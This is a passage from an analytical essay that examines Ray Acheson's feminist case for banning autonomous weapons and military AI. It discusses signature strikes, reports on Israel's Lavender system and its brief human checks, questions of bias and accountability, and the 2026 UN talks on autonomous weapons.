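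Better software could reduce misrecognition, but it wouldn't fix a bad rule for choosing targets. If a weapon's profile were any man within fifty meters of a known militant, a system that measured sex and distance perfectly would still kill the militant's neighbor. Suchman makes the general point that however precisely a weapon hits its designated target, its precision can't settle whether that person should have been a target.

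Acheson also warns that someone could deliberately program a weapon to attack people with particular markers of race, sex or other identity. Greater accuracy would make such a weapon worse, because fewer members of the group would escape. The drone evidence supports the warning about bad rules much better than this one, since officials used a crude category while claiming to protect civilians. It doesn't show that any government plans to target people for their identity.

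How much automation would add depends on what people do now. If analysts already presume without thinking that men are combatants, putting that presumption into software changes little in any single attack, though it may allow many more attacks. If they often doubt the presumption and hold back, automation would do more harm by removing that restraint. An inspector can test a written profile for its treatment of men and women more easily than an analyst's habits. But the inspector would need access to the profile, and the United States had not disclosed even the signatures that its human analysts used.

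### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In the 2025 submission, Acheson argues that these dangers are no longer hypothetical and cites Israel's use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Democracy Now! puts the number at up to 37,000. According to an excerpt in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

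Lavender recommended people as targets, but humans authorized and carried out the attacks, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Acheson uses it as an example of military AI more broadly. It is relevant to autonomous weapons because it suggests that human review may be a very weak check. Lavender differs from the drone presumption in that it reportedly selected people using data other than their sex. Officers looked at sex afterward, and it could be the last thing they verified before an attack.

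The officer's check could catch a mistake only when Lavender had marked a woman, so a man marked in error would pass. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, +972 reported that the army knew the system made errors in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and if they were all men, the check would have caught none of them. Some of those marked reportedly had no connection to a militant group, which is misrecognition. Others had only a loose connection, and whether marking them was an error depends on the rule for who counted as a militant.

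The Israeli military disputes this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military rejected "outright" the claim that its tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The Conversation quotes the military's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the military presents such systems as tools for managing intelligence.

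These accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. But Acheson overstates the case by writing that confirming the target's sex was the "only human supervision". The 20 seconds came from one source describing their own routine, and the report said only that personnel "often" acted as a rubber stamp. Logs of how long officers spent on each name, what they opened and how many men they rejected would show whether that routine was typical.

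## Why Acheson calls for prohibition rather than regulation

### How the demand grew

In the 2020 guide, Acheson calls for a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", with national laws to enforce it. The aim is to keep meaningful human control over every decision to target and attack. Acheson also wants engineers and companies to pledge not to help build these weapons, and banks and pension funds to pledge not to invest in them.

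*WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), for which Reaching Critical Will's web page credits Acheson, repeats these demands but drops the word "fully". A year earlier, Acheson had criticized France for wanting to ban only "fully" autonomous weapons. WILPF also urges governments, campaigners and tech workers to keep AI-enabled technologies away from militaries and police forces, and wants to prevent sensor-based target detection and software-generated kill lists. It names no autonomous weapon or military use of AI that it would accept if it were regulated.

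In April 2025, Acheson called for a global prohibition on all military use of AI, because "governance is insufficient" against the profits and power that developers seek. The proposal went beyond autonomous weapons partly because the UN General Assembly had asked for views on other military AI. But a ban this broad would also cover the software armies use to allocate resources and manage supply chains, so a reader could accept everything in the 2020 guide and still reject the ban.

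Two of the reasons Acheson adds in 2025 have little to do with targeting. One is that armed forces can obtain people's private data, which warrants strict data protection. The other is the energy and water that data centers consume, but this is a weak reason to single out military AI because a data center uses the same electricity whether it serves an army or a hospital.

### Bias that rules might not remove

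Regulators could require developers to test weapons for bias and reduce it. Acheson doubts this would work, because developers absorb the bias from the society around them. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (Chandler, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, makes a point that supports this doubt. An algorithm that models a population accurately has no statistical bias, but it can still carry gender bias because the population itself is unequal.

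Acheson also argues that governments are losing interest in the problem, citing new instructions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that removed "AI fairness" from the skills it expects of its research partners. Good intentions may not be enough either. Acheson gives the example of software that scores how likely victims of domestic violence are to suffer further abuse, which underestimated the danger to some women who later died.

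Soldiers also absorb the biases of the society they grow up in, so this argument needs the further claim that machines make bias worse. Acheson does say that AI amplifies bias and that an autonomous weapon would leave nobody to counteract it. This supports banning weapons that select people without a human decision, and perhaps software like Lavender, where human review may be very weak, but not rocket interceptors or programs that schedule truck repairs.

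The draft rules at the UN treat bias as something developers can manage. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the chair of the talks changed the wording from "detect, correct or mitigate" to "prevent and mitigate". Some participants wanted a stronger link to the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Without a stronger link, a developer might claim to comply by equalizing error rates between groups, even if the weapon still treated any man near a militant as a target.

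### Who answers for a killing

Acheson asks who should be punished when an autonomous weapon kills civilians: the commander who deployed it, the programmer, or the companies that developed its hardware and software. Suppose a weapon that has passed its tests mistakes a wedding party for fighters. The commander may not have foreseen the error, and the programmer may have written the code years earlier for different conditions. Criminal law generally requires some personal fault, so both might escape punishment, even if the state still owed reparations.

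Regulation could narrow this gap by requiring records of each attack and holding commanders responsible for weapons they don't adequately understand. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) praised parts of the UN draft that would require weapons to be predictable, traceable and explainable. The gap would remain widest for a weapon that changes its behavior through machine learning in ways neither its programmer nor its user understands. The accountability argument therefore supports a ban on unpredictable weapons, but not on every military use of AI, because in many of those uses an identifiable person still decides what to do.

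In one of the October 2020 papers, Acheson connects the problem to the impunity that already surrounds gendered violence. The comparison also shows a limit of human control, which makes punishment possible without making it likely. Courts often fail to punish a soldier who commits rape even when witnesses can identify him.

### Easier wars and the people who suffer in them

Acheson also argues that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home, and Acheson's guide asks whether the public will pay attention to what its government does abroad if no soldiers are "coming home in body bags". Rules requiring human control wouldn't solve this, because a piloted drone protects its crew just as well. But a ban on autonomous weapons would also leave those drones in service, so the argument fits Acheson's general opposition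 to war better than it fits either regulation or a ban.

Acheson cites drones as evidence that remote weapons lower the threshold for war, but doesn't compare how often governments used force before and after they acquired drones. Autonomous weapons could lower the threshold further because they don't need pilots, which would let a government launch far more of them.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that more precise attacks would spare civilians. Acheson replies that supporters of drones made the same promise, and that signature strikes then caused thousands of civilian casualties. That number is hard to check, because outside estimates of deaths from American strikes left out Afghanistan and the wounded. The reply fits Suchman's point that precision can't correct a wrong choice of target. But it doesn't show that drones killed more civilians than the artillery or crewed bombers an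 attacker might have used instead, and the supporters' claim depends on that comparison.

Combining the two arguments strengthens Acheson's case. If a new weapon halved civilian deaths per attack, but governments attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 percent. Anyone who defends the weapons as humane therefore has to estimate how many more attacks they would encourage.

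Acheson expects poorer countries to become testing grounds for autonomous weapons, and rich countries to use the same technology against migrants, protesters and their own poor. The American company Anduril, for example, began with border security contracts in 2017 and later moved into attack drones. States are discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which is about armed conflict, so a treaty made there could leave out policing. Human Rights Watch wants the text to refer to human rights law, which also governs the police. This concern supports a ban that covers police and border forces, but it doesn't justify prohibiting an army's supply software.

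The international situation is more mixed than Acheson suggests. Their own 2025 submission mentions China's marketing of autonomous weapons for export and India's plans to build AI-enabled drones with the United States. It also mentions AI-powered drones in Ukraine, which is defending itself against a larger invader. If only the defender in such a war obeyed a ban, the ban could harm the people Acheson wants to protect.

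### Profit and the weakness of promises

Companies have a strong interest in expanding this market. Acheson cites research finding that venture capital firms put nearly $100 billion into military technology startups from 2021 through 2023. Another study found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company received about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022.

In 2018, Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract, and executives said they wouldn't renew it. By February 2025, the company had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. This is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises, including the ones Acheson asks companies to make. But it doesn't favor prohibition over regulation, since either can be legally binding.

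Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, draws a similar lesson from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Its reported terms bar the use of OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but that clause restricts nothing if no such rule applies.

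Acheson still has to explain why a ban would survive commercial pressure when regulation would not, since the same governments that companies lobby would have to enforce both. One possible answer is that a company can more easily dispute whether human supervision was adequate than deny selling a prohibited weapon. This answer works best when inspectors can recognize the weapon. Military AI in general is harder to classify, because the same language model can summarize a fuel report or an intelligence file on a suspect. Even an autonomous weapon may be hard to recognize if a software update can remove the operator's role.

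### Abolition and human control

Acheson calls their wider politics abolitionist. In the essay for the Center for War Studies, they describe abolition as tearing down violent institutions while building alternatives that prevent harm. Governments would move money from militaries, weapons producers and police into education, housing, jobs and food. At a conference hosted by the Austrian government, WILPF urged its audience to look beyond the "killer robot" to the systems driving its development. On this view, a treaty is needed but would not be enough, because the same institutions would seek other weapons.

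Abolitionists also have a reason to distrust regulation that supporters of armed forces don't share. If states permit some autonomous weapons under conditions, they might make those weapons look legitimate. The essay doesn't explain, though, how a country would stop an invasion while dismantling its army. A reader who thinks armies are sometimes necessary can reject abolishing them and still object to machines that select targets by sex.

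The guide's demand that "weapons must be under human control" is consistent in principle with WILPF's opposition to all war, though the two may seem to conflict. Someone who opposes the death penalty can still demand fair trials for as long as it exists, and Acheson says much the same about decisions to use force.

Calling for human control and opposing weapons can lead to different policies, since someone who opposes weapons would still object to a closely supervised one. Human control can also make an attack look more carefully considered than it was, as the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets suggest. By 2025, Acheson was arguing that AI must not even "supplement" human judgment about force. By that standard, better supervision could never make an AI targeting system acceptable, although it might have satisfied the 2020 guide's demand for human control.

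### The Red Cross alternative

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended that states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ban would cover weapons that target people and weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the kinds of targets, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians, and would require human supervision. A supervised rocket interceptor could remain legal under these rules.

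The second ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, would address the most specific part of Acheson's gender argument. Developers could not lawfully give an autonomous weapon a target profile that selects people by sex, whether on purpose or through biased data.

Regulation would leave much of the rest of Acheson's argument unanswered. A weapon that lawfully attacked a truck could still kill its driver, and officials could still record him as a militant because he was a man. Planners could still accept a higher risk of killing male bystanders. Lavender would fall outside the rules because people carry out the attacks it recommends. The rules would also do nothing about the prestige of weapons or the money companies make from them.

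The ban on targeting people also lacks secure political support. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch said the prohibitions in the UN draft should extend to weapons that target people, but this change could wait for negotiations. On December 3, the ICRC law and policy blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for states to revisit a specific prohibition on such weapons. If states adopted the regulations without that prohibition, they would leave out the part that best addresses Acheson's concern.

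### Feminist analysis that leads elsewhere

Chandler agrees with much of Acheson's analysis, including the worry that software may be less likely to recognize civilian men as non-combatants. But Chandler recommends a gender-based review of military AI, in which developers would explain how a system represents gender and what they have done to reduce harm. Regulators would hold people responsible for the violence or inequity that resulted. Chandler also recommends a moratorium or ban on applications that could continue or worsen gender-based harm.

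Taken literally, that last recommendation is very broad, since almost any system trained on data from an unequal society has some such potential. The main difference is that Chandler wants reviewers to examine each system, while Acheson would rule out military AI in advance. Chandler also wants AI to reflect a wider range of bodies, abilities and emotions. That could improve a military personnel system, but in a weapon it might only help the software target more kinds of people reliably.

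Jones (2018) considers autonomous weapons together with human enhancement technologies, and draws on posthumanism and xenofeminism. Posthumanist thinkers question the sharp boundary between people and machines. Xenofeminists want to turn technology to feminist purposes instead of leaving it to those who now control it. Both ideas challenge parts of Acheson's position.

Meaningful human control, which Kanetake identifies as a focus of the negotiations, depends on separating human decisions from machine ones. Drone operators' work already blurs that distinction, because they see through sensors and choose from a list that software generates. A posthumanist could conclude from this that drones need stricter limits too, or that autonomous weapons shouldn't be singled out for a ban. Xenofeminism conflicts with Acheson's 2025 claim that "technologies designed for fascist purposes cannot be re-tasked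 for peace and justice".

### The UN talks in 2026

The CCW works by consensus, and in 2020 Acheson complained that a handful of states could block any progress toward a treaty. By 2026 a group of government experts had a detailed draft with some gaps. Acheson reported that at a consultation that January, some participants objected to a paragraph that would let states develop or acquire prohibited weapons for training and countermeasures.

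In March the number of states willing to negotiate from the draft rose from more than 40 to more than 70 within a week. Varella, who coordinates Reaching Critical Will, also reported that the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella called for a treaty "prohibiting and regulating" autonomous weapons, less than a year after Acheson, a colleague in the same program, had dismissed governance as insufficient.

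Reaching Critical Will's *E-News, March 2026* (2026) still made the larger demand, urging governments to stop integrating AI into their militaries and to prohibit autonomous weapons through the UN. The two positions are compatible if the treaty is a first step, but holding both makes WILPF's diplomacy more flexible than its formal submissions suggest.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, according to a United Nations transcript. Supporters of a treaty then hoped that the CCW's review conference in November would open negotiations. By the middle of that conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

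On November 21 governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft the rules and that governments left open whether they would be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The decision therefore falls short of the treaty in Acheson's 2020 guide, and even further short of the 2025 demand.

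According to an August briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026), supporters can also propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the CCW, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if at least 65 of the convention's members agree. There are 98 supporters, but some may not be members, and others may not want to bypass consensus. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.
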